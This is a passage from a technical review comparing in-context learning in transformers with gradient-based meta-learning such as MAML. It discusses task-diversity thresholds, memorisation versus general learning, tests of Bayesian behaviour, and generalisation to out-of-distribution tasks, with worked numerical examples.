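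A function vector is only a partial counterpart to MAML's adapted weights. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) finds that effective vectors tend to appear only at key tokens, such as the colon before an answer, rather than staying active throughout. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that task vectors, which are taken from the model's overall activations instead of selected heads, recover only part of the effect of the examples. Some tasks may also need more than one vector. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), a model given a task vector for converting letters to upper case produced the right letter but not reliably the right case.

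### Objections to the Bayesian account

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for a property that Bayesian predictions must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. A learner gains no information from data it generates itself, so generating more data shouldn't change its predictions on average. With the unknown coin, the probability of heads after two heads and one tail is 3/5. If the learner generates another toss, its next prediction is 4/6 after a head and 3/6 after a tail. The average, 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6, is still 3/5.

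The researchers gave Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models sequences of 50 simulated coin flips and had them continue the sequences. Most models satisfied the property over 25 further flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more frequent over 100. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. In Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty also fell more slowly with extra data than Bayesian inference requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

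One reply is that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of an error on each item, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 items and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues anticipated this by removing outliers and using short continuations, so accumulated errors can't easily explain the failures on normally distributed numbers. They also suggest that training to follow instructions may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 on coin flips.

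Another reply is that lists in ordinary text often have trends, so a Bayesian learner that allowed for trends could fail the test even when the data had none. But this defence can make the hypothesis empty, because any model that predicts one token at a time assigns a probability to every whole sequence, and each of its predictions follows from those probabilities by conditioning. Calling a model Bayesian is informative only if we specify which tasks it averages over. Falck and colleagues specified tasks whose examples are independent draws.

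*Learning Source Structure* (2026) points out that a low average loss doesn't establish Bayesian behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues answer this objection by comparing the transformer's predictions with the exact posterior at every position. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, so the transformer couldn't have memorised them.

However, dividing the probability equally among the unused outputs gives the exact posterior for that task. After 17 pairs, each of the three remaining outputs has probability 1/3. A network can follow this simple rule without representing any complete mapping. The hidden-state task is better evidence because it has no such shortcut. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to the function the network computes, and to tasks where the learner can update its beliefs one observation at a time.

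The derivation of the posterior mean is similarly limited because it constrains the network only on examples that training can produce. *Learning Source Structure* describes experiments by Panwar and colleagues in which transformers closely followed the Bayesian predictor on the families of functions they had trained on, but departed from it on other families.

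## Does training produce a general learner or a store of known tasks?

Training often uses a finite list of tasks. Suppose the outer loop used only two lines, with slopes 1 and 2. A network could lower its loss either by identifying which line the examples come from or by estimating the slope from scratch, as the formula for ŵ does.

Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the examples are (1, 1) and (2, 2), which fit the training slope 1. A network that recognizes only the two training slopes, 1 and 2, assigns slope 1 a probability of 0.92 and estimates 1.08. The formula, which assumes slopes spread around 2 with a variance of 1, gives 1.17, so recognition is more accurate here. For the earlier examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), however, recognition gives 2.00 and the formula gives 2.83. More examples of slope 3 would only increase the probability that the first network assigns to slope 2. Training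 does not penalize this error because the training loss never includes slope 3.

Researchers usually call the recognition strategy memorisation. The network has memorised the list of tasks, though it may never have seen the particular examples before.

### A threshold in the number of training tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of pretraining tasks and measured which strategy a transformer learned. Each task was a vector of eight regression weights. They drew the vectors from a normal distribution before training and then kept them fixed. The inputs and noise were new in every sequence. Each sequence held up to 16 examples, and the eight-layer transformer trained on 128 million sequences regardless of the number of tasks.

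They compared its predictions with those of a memorising estimator and ridge regression. The memorising estimator averages the training vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better, as in the two-slope case. It has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, while ridge regression has the lowest possible loss on new tasks from the same normal distribution.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorising estimator and did poorly on new tasks. With more training tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The researchers also tested it on tasks halfway between two training tasks. On these, it did no better than the memorising estimator with 32 training tasks, did better but fell short of ridge regression with 1,024, and matched ridge regression with 32,768.

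Training the transformer on more sequences without adding tasks revealed the threshold. The extra training made the transformer more like the memorising estimator when there were fewer than about 16,000 tasks, and more like ridge regression when there were more than about 33,000. The threshold was in the same place whether the extra sequences came from doubling the batch size or doubling the number of training steps.

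Above the threshold, the transformer therefore settled on a solution with a higher training loss than the memorising estimator's. Raventós and colleagues call this non-Bayesian, because Bayes' rule with the training tasks as the prior gives the memorising estimator. To test whether the network had stored the tasks imprecisely, they replaced each task in the memorising estimator with a small normal distribution around it and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this smoothed estimator, so imprecise storage of this kind can't explain the result.

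The threshold rose from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. This increase is slow compared with the number of tasks needed to cover the space of weight vectors, which grows exponentially with the dimension. A smaller, four-layer transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, so a model with less capacity stopped memorising at a smaller number of tasks. Weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights during training, also lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

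*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a theoretical study, finds a similar dependence on the number of tasks. The training loss falls however many tasks there are, but the test loss falls only with many tasks and rises with few. The boundary between the two cases is roughly where the test error is six times the training error.

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports an experiment that divided 1.2 million training prompts among 24 to 192 tasks, so more tasks meant fewer prompts for each. Adding tasks narrowed the gap between errors on training tasks and errors on new ones. A kernel learner, whose features are fixed in advance, became more accurate on new tasks but less accurate on the training tasks. For a learner that could also train its features, the main change was better accuracy on new tasks. Greater task diversity therefore doesn't always reduce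 accuracy on training tasks by much.

### From stored answers to learning from examples

In regression, the query reveals nothing about the task, so even a memorising network needs the examples. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) used image tasks in which the query can reveal the task. Each task was made from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by multiplying the pixels by a random matrix and shuffling the ten labels. A 7 in one task looks nothing like a 7 in another. The transformer had to label each image after seeing earlier images with their labels.

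The trained transformers behaved in three different ways, depending on the number of tasks:

| Number of training tasks | Effect of examples on known tasks | Effect of examples on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Small | None, because the network already knows the answers | None |
| Intermediate | Accuracy rises as the network identifies the task | Little or none |
| Large | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises |

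The last kind of behaviour needed at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks. It also extended to tasks built from Fashion-MNIST, a different collection containing pictures of clothing.

The network also had to be large enough. Raventós and colleagues found that larger networks need more tasks before they stop memorising. These findings can both be true, because a network needs some capacity to learn a general procedure, while further capacity makes it easier to store tasks. Kirsch and colleagues found that the number of weights mattered less than the size of the state, which is the memory available for information from the examples. Among the architectures they compared, those with similar state sizes learned about equally well, even with very different numbers of weights.

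Too many tasks could also prevent learning within the time available. The loss often stayed almost flat for tens of thousands of steps before it dropped sharply. More tasks lengthened this plateau and larger batches shortened it. Some networks were still on the plateau when training stopped after 50,000 steps. The plateau disappeared when Kirsch and colleagues used the same label order for part of every batch. The network could then memorise an easy part of the problem first, which helped it reach a general solution.

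Kwon (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, reports instead that diversity shortens the plateau. But Kirsch and colleagues measured diversity by counting tasks, while Kwon's measure depends on how many separate directions the task vectors cover. By Kwon's measure, a thousand regression tasks that differ only in their first weight are less diverse than ten tasks that each use a different weight. Many similar tasks may therefore make training harder without providing the variety that helps.

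### Data that both strategies can fit

Santoro and colleagues shuffled the labels between tasks so that their network couldn't store them. In ordinary text, however, most words keep much the same meaning from one document to the next. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues therefore gave every class of handwritten character a permanent label. A transformer saw eight labelled characters and had to label a ninth. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character's class appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could either copy the right label from the examples or remember it from training.

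Two tests separated these strategies. The test for in-context learning used new characters with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so the model could find the answer only in the examples. The test for stored knowledge used familiar characters with their usual labels, but no example came from the query's class.

In-context learning became stronger when more of the sequences were bursty, when there were more classes, when a class could have several labels, and when the characters within a class varied more. Variation makes a character harder to recognise in either strategy, but it apparently hurt storage more than copying. Architecture also mattered, since LSTMs of the same size as the transformer never rose above chance on the in-context test.

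In most of these experiments, training that strengthened one strategy weakened the other. Transformers learned both when a few classes were very common and most were rare. Chan and colleagues used Zipf distributions, in which the frequency of a class is proportional to 1/rankᵅ. With α = 1, the most common class appears 100 times as often as the hundredth. At this setting, the transformer memorised the labels of the ten most common classes but not those of the rare ones, and it could still learn new classes from examples. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow a Zipf distribution with α close to 1. This may help explain why language models can use both strategies, although the experiment used images in short sequences.

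### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran almost the same experiment for up to 50 million steps in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded, while the training loss kept falling and stored knowledge slowly improved. Every training sequence was bursty, so copying alone would have solved the task.

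The results suggest that the network's copying mechanism itself weakened, rather than surviving while stored labels came to dominate the output. The in-context test compared only the outputs for 0 and 1, neither of which was the stored label. If copying had remained intact, the output for the correct label should still have been the higher of the two.

Singh and colleagues suspect that the two strategies, storing labels and copying them from the context, compete for space in the network's activations. In-context learning lasted longer in networks with wider activations. When the training data allowed only one strategy, extra width helped networks store labels but didn't consistently help them copy. The benefit of width in the main experiment therefore more likely came from reduced competition than from better copying.

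A penalty on large weights kept in-context learning from fading for as long as Singh and colleagues trained the network, but the network then stored few labels or none. The penalty also helped when it applied only to the feedforward layers or the image encoder, but not when it applied only to attention. This fits the idea that stored labels are mostly outside the attention layers. Singh and colleagues suggest that the network eventually relies on stored labels because the softmax always gives some attention to the wrong examples, so copying labels from the context can't reduce the loss as far as recalling stored ones. They didn't test this explanation.

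More classes slowed the decline, as did a moderate Zipf distribution, but deeper networks showed no clear advantage. None of the experiments involved training a language model, so the results can't establish whether the same decline would eventually occur in one. The many rare words in text could delay it.

### Why the general solution can come first

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain these changes as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They describe a network's predictions as a weighted average of those of a memorising estimator and a general one. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

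η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising estimator's average loss is on the training tasks. C is a penalty for its greater complexity, which grows with the number of tasks because the memorising estimator must contain them all. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each estimator. The formula has three fitted constants: γ, α and the weight on complexity.

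Early in training, N is small and C decides the outcome, so the general solution comes first. The first term then grows until memorisation takes over, at

N* = (C / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

More tasks delay this moment by raising C and by making the two estimators' predictions more alike, which lowers ΔL. If α were 0.5, doubling C and halving ΔL would make the change take 16 times as long.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, classification and a task in which the network had to infer the mix of coloured balls in an urn. On regression, the formula used only three constants for checkpoints from 11 training runs and explained 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. It also fitted the other two tasks closely. They fitted the constants to the same networks, but the formula also worked for numbers of tasks and training steps that they left out. Wider feedforward layers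 lowered the complexity penalty and led to more memorisation, in line with what Raventós and colleagues found for their small transformer.

The two groups disagree about what happens when a model trains on very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that a transformer above the threshold only came closer to the general solution. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw the model drift slowly towards memorisation even with many tasks. On their account, the threshold may just be the number of tasks above which researchers stop training before memorisation takes over. But N* also becomes infinite if ΔL falls to zero, so the formula allows a general solution that lasts.

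They also dispute the label "non-Bayesian". Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer if the prior is the normal distribution that produced the training tasks. It can also be rational for a learner that knows only the training tasks but gives simpler solutions a higher prior probability.

### Two thresholds instead of one

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence that a general solution can be either temporary or lasting. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. A general learner has to estimate the 90 free probabilities of a ten-symbol chain by counting which symbols follow which. A network that has memorised 1,024 chains needs only 10 bits of information to identify the right one, so it can predict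 well after a shorter sequence.

The transformer memorised the chains when their number was below a first threshold. Between the first and second thresholds, it first learned the general method and later switched to memorisation. Above the second threshold, it kept the general method for as long as training continued.

Gibson and colleagues attribute the first threshold to a race between two circuits in the network. Once there were enough chains, the general circuit took the same time to form regardless of their number. The second threshold seems to be a storage limit, because above it the network couldn't reliably encode and retrieve any of the chains.

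The general solution lasted longer as the number of chains K approached the second threshold K₂, roughly in proportion to 1/(K₂ − K)². At 90% of K₂, it would last 25 times as long as at 50%. A temporary solution close to the threshold can therefore look permanent, and no finite training run can prove that a solution is permanent. The argument for permanence depends on the storage limit and on extrapolation from this curve.

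The circuits also differed. The general method used an induction head. The memorising circuit pooled information from the whole sequence into a vector that represented the chain, and later layers used this vector to retrieve the stored probabilities. This vector is much like the function vectors in language models. Finding a function vector therefore doesn't establish that a model can learn new tasks, because the model may only be recognising a known one.

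### Training on one type of task or several

All these experiments varied the number of tasks, but a network might also memorise a few learning methods and apply them to new tasks. Wu and colleagues studied this with three types of classification task, each best solved by a different method. In the first type, a point belonged to the class whose labelled points had the largest total dot product with it, which suits a matching network. In the second, it belonged to the class with the nearest prototype. In the third, the label depended on the sum of the point's coordinates relative to a hidden centre, which suits an amortised learner.

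They trained a transformer on one type of task at a time and compared it with a specialist, a network built around the best method for that type. On unseen tasks of the same type, the transformer was almost as accurate as the specialist and drew nearly the same boundaries between classes. Theorem 2.1 established only that suitable transformer weights exist, but here training found weights that gave the same behaviour.

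They then trained the transformer on a mixture of all three types, and it still came close to each specialist on that specialist's own type. None of the specialists matched this when trained on the mixture, because each could use only its own method.

The transformer might have learned the three methods and a way to choose between them. Other researchers call this explanation algorithm selection. Wu and colleagues tested it with a fourth type of task that was absent from training, in which points within a certain distance of the origin had one label and all others had the second. None of the three methods can do better than guessing on this task, so a network that only chose between them wouldn't improve with more examples. The transformer's accuracy rose with more examples, although it stayed below the best possible.

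In a second test, Wu and colleagues kept the three familiar types of task but changed the distribution of the inputs. Accuracy fell as the inputs moved further from those in training, and they conclude that the transformer hadn't learned the three methods in a form that works for any inputs. This is weaker evidence against algorithm selection, because a network could choose between three approximations that are accurate only near the training inputs. It is harder to explain the results on the fourth type of task this way. Together, the tests suggest that the transformer learned a procedure more flexible than a choice between three known methods, but still fitted to its training inputs.

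Wu and colleagues also used MAML to train a transformer to adapt to a new domain, or distribution of regression tasks. After fine-tuning on 64 tasks from the new domain, it did better than a transformer with ordinary training. With 1,024 tasks the advantage was marginal, so MAML helped mainly when new tasks were scarce.

### What MAML's initialisation contains

MAML does not need to store its update rule in the weights, but its initialisation could still contain most of what it needs for a new task. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu et al., 2019) considers two explanations for MAML's success. The initialisation might allow a few gradient steps to change the internal features substantially (rapid learning), or it might already contain features that suit new tasks, so that little has to change (feature reuse).

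They trained an image network with MAML in the usual way, then froze some of its layers while it adapted to new tasks. The network had four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, followed by an output layer. The table shows its accuracy on five-way MiniImagenet tasks.

| Layers frozen during adaptation | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 63.1% |
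| First two | 46.4% | 62.6% |
| All four convolutional layers | 46.3% | 61.0% |

Adapting only the output layer worked almost as well as adapting every layer. When every layer was adapted, the convolutional layers' activations before and after adaptation scored above 0.9 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, while the output layer's scored below 0.5. The output layer has to change because the same output unit may stand for "dog" in one task and "airplane" in another.

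This led them to a simpler method, Almost No Inner Loop (ANIL), which adapts only the output layer in both training and testing. It scored 46.7% and 61.5% on the same benchmark. On Omniglot tasks with 20 classes and one example of each, it scored 96.2%, compared with 93.7% for MAML. In a reinforcement learning task where a simulated robot had to run in a given direction, ANIL's average return was 363, compared with 170 for MAML. ANIL also adapted to new tasks about four times as fast as MAML.

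Raghu and colleagues removed the output layer after training and classified each query by comparing its features with those of the examples. A network trained with MAML can thus work as a metric-based learner that computes no gradients at test time. The inner loop still seems to matter during training. When they trained a network on many tasks without adapting it to each one, its features were worse than random ones.

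Finn and Levine's theorem shows that a single gradient step can carry out very complex learning procedures. In models trained on these benchmarks, the step did something much simpler, fitting a classifier to features that hardly changed.

Features help with new tasks only if the tasks have something in common. MAML did poorly on the scrambled MNIST tasks of Kirsch and colleagues, which share few visual features. After 99 examples, it labelled the next image correctly 53.7% of the time, compared with 70.3% for gradient descent without a learned initialisation and 73.7% for the transformer. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that MAML may learn slowly there because it relies on reusing features.

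MAML's tendency to reuse features may also be a disadvantage when new tasks come from another domain. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes BOIL, a variant that does the opposite of ANIL by freezing the output layer and adapting the features. BOIL outperformed MAML and ANIL on such tasks.

### What each method leaves in the weights

Hoppmann and Scholz divide what a meta-learner must learn into knowledge common to all tasks and knowledge specific to one task. MAML stores the common knowledge in the initialisation and the task-specific knowledge in the changes the inner loop makes. The features MAML reuses also work for classes that were absent from training, so feature reuse is different from memorising a list of tasks.

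A model that learns in its forward pass must store both its learning procedure and its knowledge of particular tasks in the same weights. Training can replace the procedure with memorized solutions to the training tasks while the training loss continues to fall, so only tests on new tasks would reveal the change.

MAML can't lose its update rule in this way, because the rule is part of the program. After training on slopes 1 and 2, its initialisation would be 1.5. On the task with slope 3, the steps from the earlier example would move the slope to 2.25 and then to about 2.63, while the network that had memorised the two slopes would stay at 2.

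## What happens on tasks unlike those seen in training?

A line with slope 3 is an out-of-distribution task for a model trained only on slopes 1 and 2, because that training distribution would never produce it. The main theoretical argument for MAML is about such tasks. Finn (2018), in *Learning to Learn with Gradients*, a doctoral thesis on MAML and its extensions, calls a learner consistent if it finds the true function of a task when given unlimited examples of it. For every query with true answer y*, this means

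g(query, examples; θ) → y* as the number of examples → ∞

The definition doesn't mention the training distribution, so a consistent learner has to succeed even on a task that contradicts everything in its training.

Gradient-based learners have this property, according to the argument, because gradient steps reduce the loss on the new task's own examples. Training affects only where the descent starts. The minimum of the loss depends only on the examples, and with unlimited examples it is the true function. No such argument covers a learner that adapts in a forward pass, because its whole learning procedure comes from training, which tested it only on the training tasks. Finn writes that one "can only hope" such learners extrapolate well, however large the new dataset is.

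The argument holds only if the network can represent the true function and gradient descent reaches the lowest loss. Finn grants that gradient descent is certain to do this only for convex problems, where every local minimum is a global minimum. For deep networks, the thesis relies on evidence that large networks trained by stochastic gradient descent usually reach a low training error. The definition of consistency is also based on the number of examples but not the number of gradient steps, and a learner that stops after one step isn't consistent even when fitting a line.

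### A line with slope 10

Suppose the model y = wx again starts at w = 2 with a step size of 0.2, but the true slope is now 10. The examples are (1, 10) and (2, 20). Each gradient step halves the distance to the true slope, as before, so the weight moves to 6, 8, 9, then 9.5, and approaches 10.

A forward-pass learner that has stored exactly one such step estimates a slope of 6. More examples with the same inputs don't help, because the average gradient stays the same. But a forward-pass learner could also have learned ridge regression. With a prior mean of 2 and a penalty of 1, the earlier formula for ŵ reduces to

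ŵ = (2 + Σxy) / (1 + Σx²)

The estimate is 52/6, or 8.67, for the two examples and 5002/501, or 9.98, for 200 examples (100 copies of each). The table also includes the network that memorised the slopes 1 and 2, and a ridge learner with a penalty of 100. That penalty would be right if the training slopes had clustered ten times as tightly around 2.

| Learner | Estimate from 2 examples | Estimate from 200 examples |
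|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, real or implicit | 6 | 6 |
| Three gradient steps | 9 | 9 |
| Gradient steps without limit | 10 | 10 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 1 | 8.67 | 9.98 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 100 | 2.38 | 8.67 |
| Memorised slopes 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |

Ridge regression is consistent here without any test-time gradient. Removing the gradient therefore removes the guarantee, but not always the ability.

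The prior determines how many examples the learner needs, and with the tighter prior it needs 100 times as many to reach 8.67. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves more generally that the posterior concentrates on the true task as examples accumulate, at a rate that depends on the pretraining distribution. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the prior density is continuous. The memorising network doesn't meet this condition because its prior is zero everywhere except at two slopes.

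The ridge rows also assume that the network computes the formula. If the training slopes had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, a slope of 10 would be eight standard deviations away, and the outer loop would almost never have included such a task. A trained network might follow the formula closely between 0 and 4 but do something else at 10, and only experiments can show whether the assumption holds there.

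### When gradient steps fail

MAML can fail on the same line if the inputs change. The examples (2, 20) and (4, 40) still have slope 10, but the loss now curves four times as sharply. A step of 0.2 therefore multiplies the weight's error by 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1, and the weight alternates between 2 and 18 forever. With larger inputs, it would move further from 10 at every step. The ridge formula gives 202/21, or about 9.62, for these examples.

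A user who checks the loss on the examples will see that it isn't falling and can easily fix the problem, since any smaller step size works. A step size of 0.1 reaches 10 at once. The guarantee therefore depends partly on a person or program that checks the loss and changes the settings.

A MAML user can also change the model itself. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) compares MAML with meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), in which a network with fixed weights must work out the meaning of new strings of symbols from examples. If a task contains symbols that were absent from training, a MAML user can add weights for them and learn those weights by gradient descent. How well this works depends on how rich the new examples are. An MLC model has no comparable procedure and may be limited to the specific task it was trained on.

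### Shifted sine waves and characters

Finn and Levine compared MAML with two forward-pass learners, SNAIL and MetaNet, on tasks outside the training range. They trained the learners on sine waves with amplitudes from 0.1 to 5 and phases from 0 to π, giving five examples of each wave, then tested them on amplitudes from 5 to 10 and phases from π to 2π. In a second experiment, they sheared or rescaled Omniglot images and had the learners distinguish five characters, given one example of each.

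All the methods did about equally well on tasks from the training range. Errors grew as tasks moved further outside that range, and MAML's grew least. Extra gradient steps helped MAML on familiar sine waves and helped even more outside the training range. On 20-way Omniglot tasks, a MAML network took 100 gradient steps without losing test accuracy. A randomly initialised network fitted the same 20 examples perfectly but did very badly on new images.

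These results support MAML, but they don't test consistency, which is a claim about unlimited examples. With one or five examples, a learner has to rely on its assumptions. The experiments suggest that the assumptions built into gradient descent from a good initialisation worked better under these shifts than the ones SNAIL and MetaNet had learned. The SNAIL model for sine waves was also tiny by current standards, with only eight numbers in each attention key. Finn and Levine call it recurrent, but it combined convolutions with attention.

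Other comparisons have favored learners with memory. Hoppmann and Scholz cite a reinforcement learning study in which MAML received a reward of about −500 on out-of-distribution tasks, while learners with memory received about −100. They point out that MAML relies on the assumption that the best weights for different tasks are close enough together for a few gradient steps to reach any of them from one starting point. This assumption fails when a task's best weights are far from that starting point. MAML might still solve such a task with more steps, but a test that allows only a few would not show this.

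### Large budgets in reinforcement learning

Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) gave learners much more time to adapt in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They compared MAML with RL² and with VariBAD, a forward-pass learner whose recurrent encoder summarises the task for the part of the network that chooses actions. They also tested versions of RL² and VariBAD that kept training all their weights by gradient descent on the new task.

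In the navigation tasks, an agent started at the centre of a circle and had to reach an unknown goal on the edge. Training goals lay on one side of the circle and test goals on another. The reward rose as the agent approached the goal, except in a sparse version, where it was zero unless the agent was close. In other tasks, a simulated two-legged robot called a half-cheetah had to run at speeds outside its training range, or switch from running at a set speed to running as far as possible. In the hardest test, the agent had to switch between controlling the half-cheetah and a four-legged "ant".

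The researchers scored each learner by its return, or total reward, relative to two reference agents:

score = (return after adaptation − return of an untrained agent) / (return after training from scratch − return of an untrained agent)

A score of 1 means the learner ended up as good as an agent trained from scratch on the test task with the same budget, and a score of 0 means it was no better than an untrained agent.

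| Learner | Navigation | Sparse navigation | New speeds | Speed to distance | Cheetah and ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL² with gradient steps | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD with gradient steps | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

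With fixed weights, neither forward-pass learner adapted to most of the new tasks. Their negative scores on navigation mean that training had made them worse than an untrained agent, perhaps because they headed for the wrong side of the circle. Adding gradient steps raised every score in the table. VariBAD then matched or slightly beat MAML on three of the four tasks where MAML succeeded.

The gradient-based versions had 2 to 10 million time steps on each new task, far more than in few-shot learning. For navigation, 2 million steps are 20,000 attempts at reaching the goal. RL² and VariBAD with fixed weights had only a few attempts, as in their normal use. The table therefore shows that the fixed-weight versions fail within a few attempts on these tasks, but not that they would still fail after 20,000. The forward-pass learners were also small recurrent networks, so the scores are weak evidence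 about transformers.

A score of 1 doesn't show that meta-training helped, because training from scratch reaches it too. On most of the new navigation tasks, RL² and VariBAD with gradient steps took longer to reach their best performance than an agent trained from scratch. In the speed tasks, meta-training tended to save time if the training speed was closer to the new speed than zero was. By that rule, training an agent to run at about 1.5 should give it a head start on 2.5, but training it to run backwards at 1.5 should not.

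MAML's score of 0.00 on sparse navigation shows how the consistency argument can fail when a learner collects its own data. An agent trained to go left kept going left and never came near a goal on the right, so its reward was always zero. MAML's gradient in reinforcement learning depends on rewards, and Xiong and colleagues found that it stayed at exactly zero throughout adaptation. More such data would add no information. VariBAD did somewhat better because it also trains components that predict the environment and the expected reward. These components kept changing even without rewards, which altered the agent's behaviour more or less at random and sometimes sent it toward the goal.

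RL² overtook MAML when Xiong and colleagues continued meta-training on many tasks from the new range instead of adapting to one. On a scale where 1 matches a learner meta-trained from scratch on the new range, RL² scored 0.84 on navigation and 0.71 on sparse navigation, compared with 0.70 and −0.02 for MAML. The researchers suggest that varied new tasks teach the recurrent network to identify tasks again, while a single task leads it to overfit.

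They also point out that adding gradient steps to a forward-pass learner is difficult in practice because someone has to notice that a task is out of distribution and switch the steps on. Leaving them on all the time sometimes temporarily reduced performance on familiar tasks.

### Transformers on rescaled and unfamiliar functions

Transformers have done better than the recurrent learners on some shifts. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) trained a 12-layer transformer on noiseless linear functions of 20 inputs. The researchers then multiplied either the task's weights or all of the inputs by a constant. The table gives the squared error after 40 examples, scaled so that always answering zero would give an error of 1 on the original tasks.

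| Factor | Error with rescaled task weights | Error with rescaled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

Least squares would have zero error in every row, as would gradient descent with a suitable step size and enough steps. The transformer came close to zero error when the task weights changed, so it had learned a procedure that works for larger slopes than its training data usually contained. It was much less accurate when the inputs changed, although rescaling the inputs does not make regression mathematically harder.

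Other shifts gave mixed results. With noisy labels, the transformer's error followed that of least squares, including a peak when the number of examples was close to the number of input dimensions. When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, the transformer matched least squares for the first ten examples and then stopped improving. Larger models were usually more accurate under shifts, even where they were hardly more accurate on the training distribution.

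Garg and colleagues also trained a transformer on the outputs of random two-layer neural networks and tested it on linear functions. They compared it with a two-layer network that Adam, a form of gradient descent, trained on the same examples:

| Examples of the linear function | Transformer's error | Error of the network trained by Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

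The transformer did slightly better than gradient descent with few examples, but gradient descent did better with many. This would be expected if the forward pass approximates a learning procedure well, with errors that matter only once there is enough data for high accuracy.

Linear functions are not very different from what such a transformer was trained on, because a two-layer network can imitate them. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) tested the same architecture on functions less like those in its training data. A transformer trained on a mixture of dense linear functions, which use all 20 inputs, and sparse ones, which use only two, could choose between the two types and was nearly as accurate on each as a model trained on that type alone. But a transformer trained only on sparse functions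 did badly on dense ones, and one trained only on dense functions did badly on sparse ones.

They then trained a transformer on straight lines and cosine waves and gave it examples from a weighted sum of the two. When one part dominated, the transformer made reasonable predictions by treating the function as a pure line or a pure wave. It had learned each type of function but not how to add them, and its predictions were erratic when both parts mattered.

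The transformer also failed on waves whose frequencies had hardly appeared in training, though it handled less rare frequencies well. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 of the billion training sequences had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on how well the training data cover the possible functions than on any general ability to extrapolate. They didn't test a gradient-based learner on these functions, so the experiment doesn't show that MAML would have done better with as few examples.

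By contrast, Wu and colleagues' transformer improved with examples on a type of classification task absent from its training. Neither result applies directly to language models, because both transformers trained only on made-up functions.

### How much of the task space training must cover

How far a transformer generalises depends on the range of its training tasks as well as their number, which has its own threshold. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of range in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, using linear functions whose ten weights form a vector of length 1. Together, these vectors form a sphere. The researchers drew the training tasks from a cap around one pole and varied the angle from the pole to the cap's edge.

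Transformers trained on small spherical caps were accurate only inside them. Once the cap's angle reached about 120°, they were equally accurate over the entire sphere, including the region opposite the pole. This threshold stayed at about 120° with other numbers of inputs and with two, three or ten layers, but rose to about 135° with noisy labels.

In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere, so the transformer had to generalise only to the untrained 6%. The threshold was about the same in three dimensions, where the cap covers 75%. Some generalisation beyond the cap appeared at much smaller angles, from about 45°, where the cap covers less than 1% of the ten-dimensional sphere.

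The transformers generalised partly because they only approximated the best Bayesian estimator for the training distribution. That estimator averages only over weight vectors inside the cap, so it can't converge to one outside, even with unlimited examples. The transformers were more accurate than this estimator on tasks near the opposite pole. The specialised solutions also had an advantage with short prompts, where transformers trained on small caps were more accurate on their own tasks than least squares.

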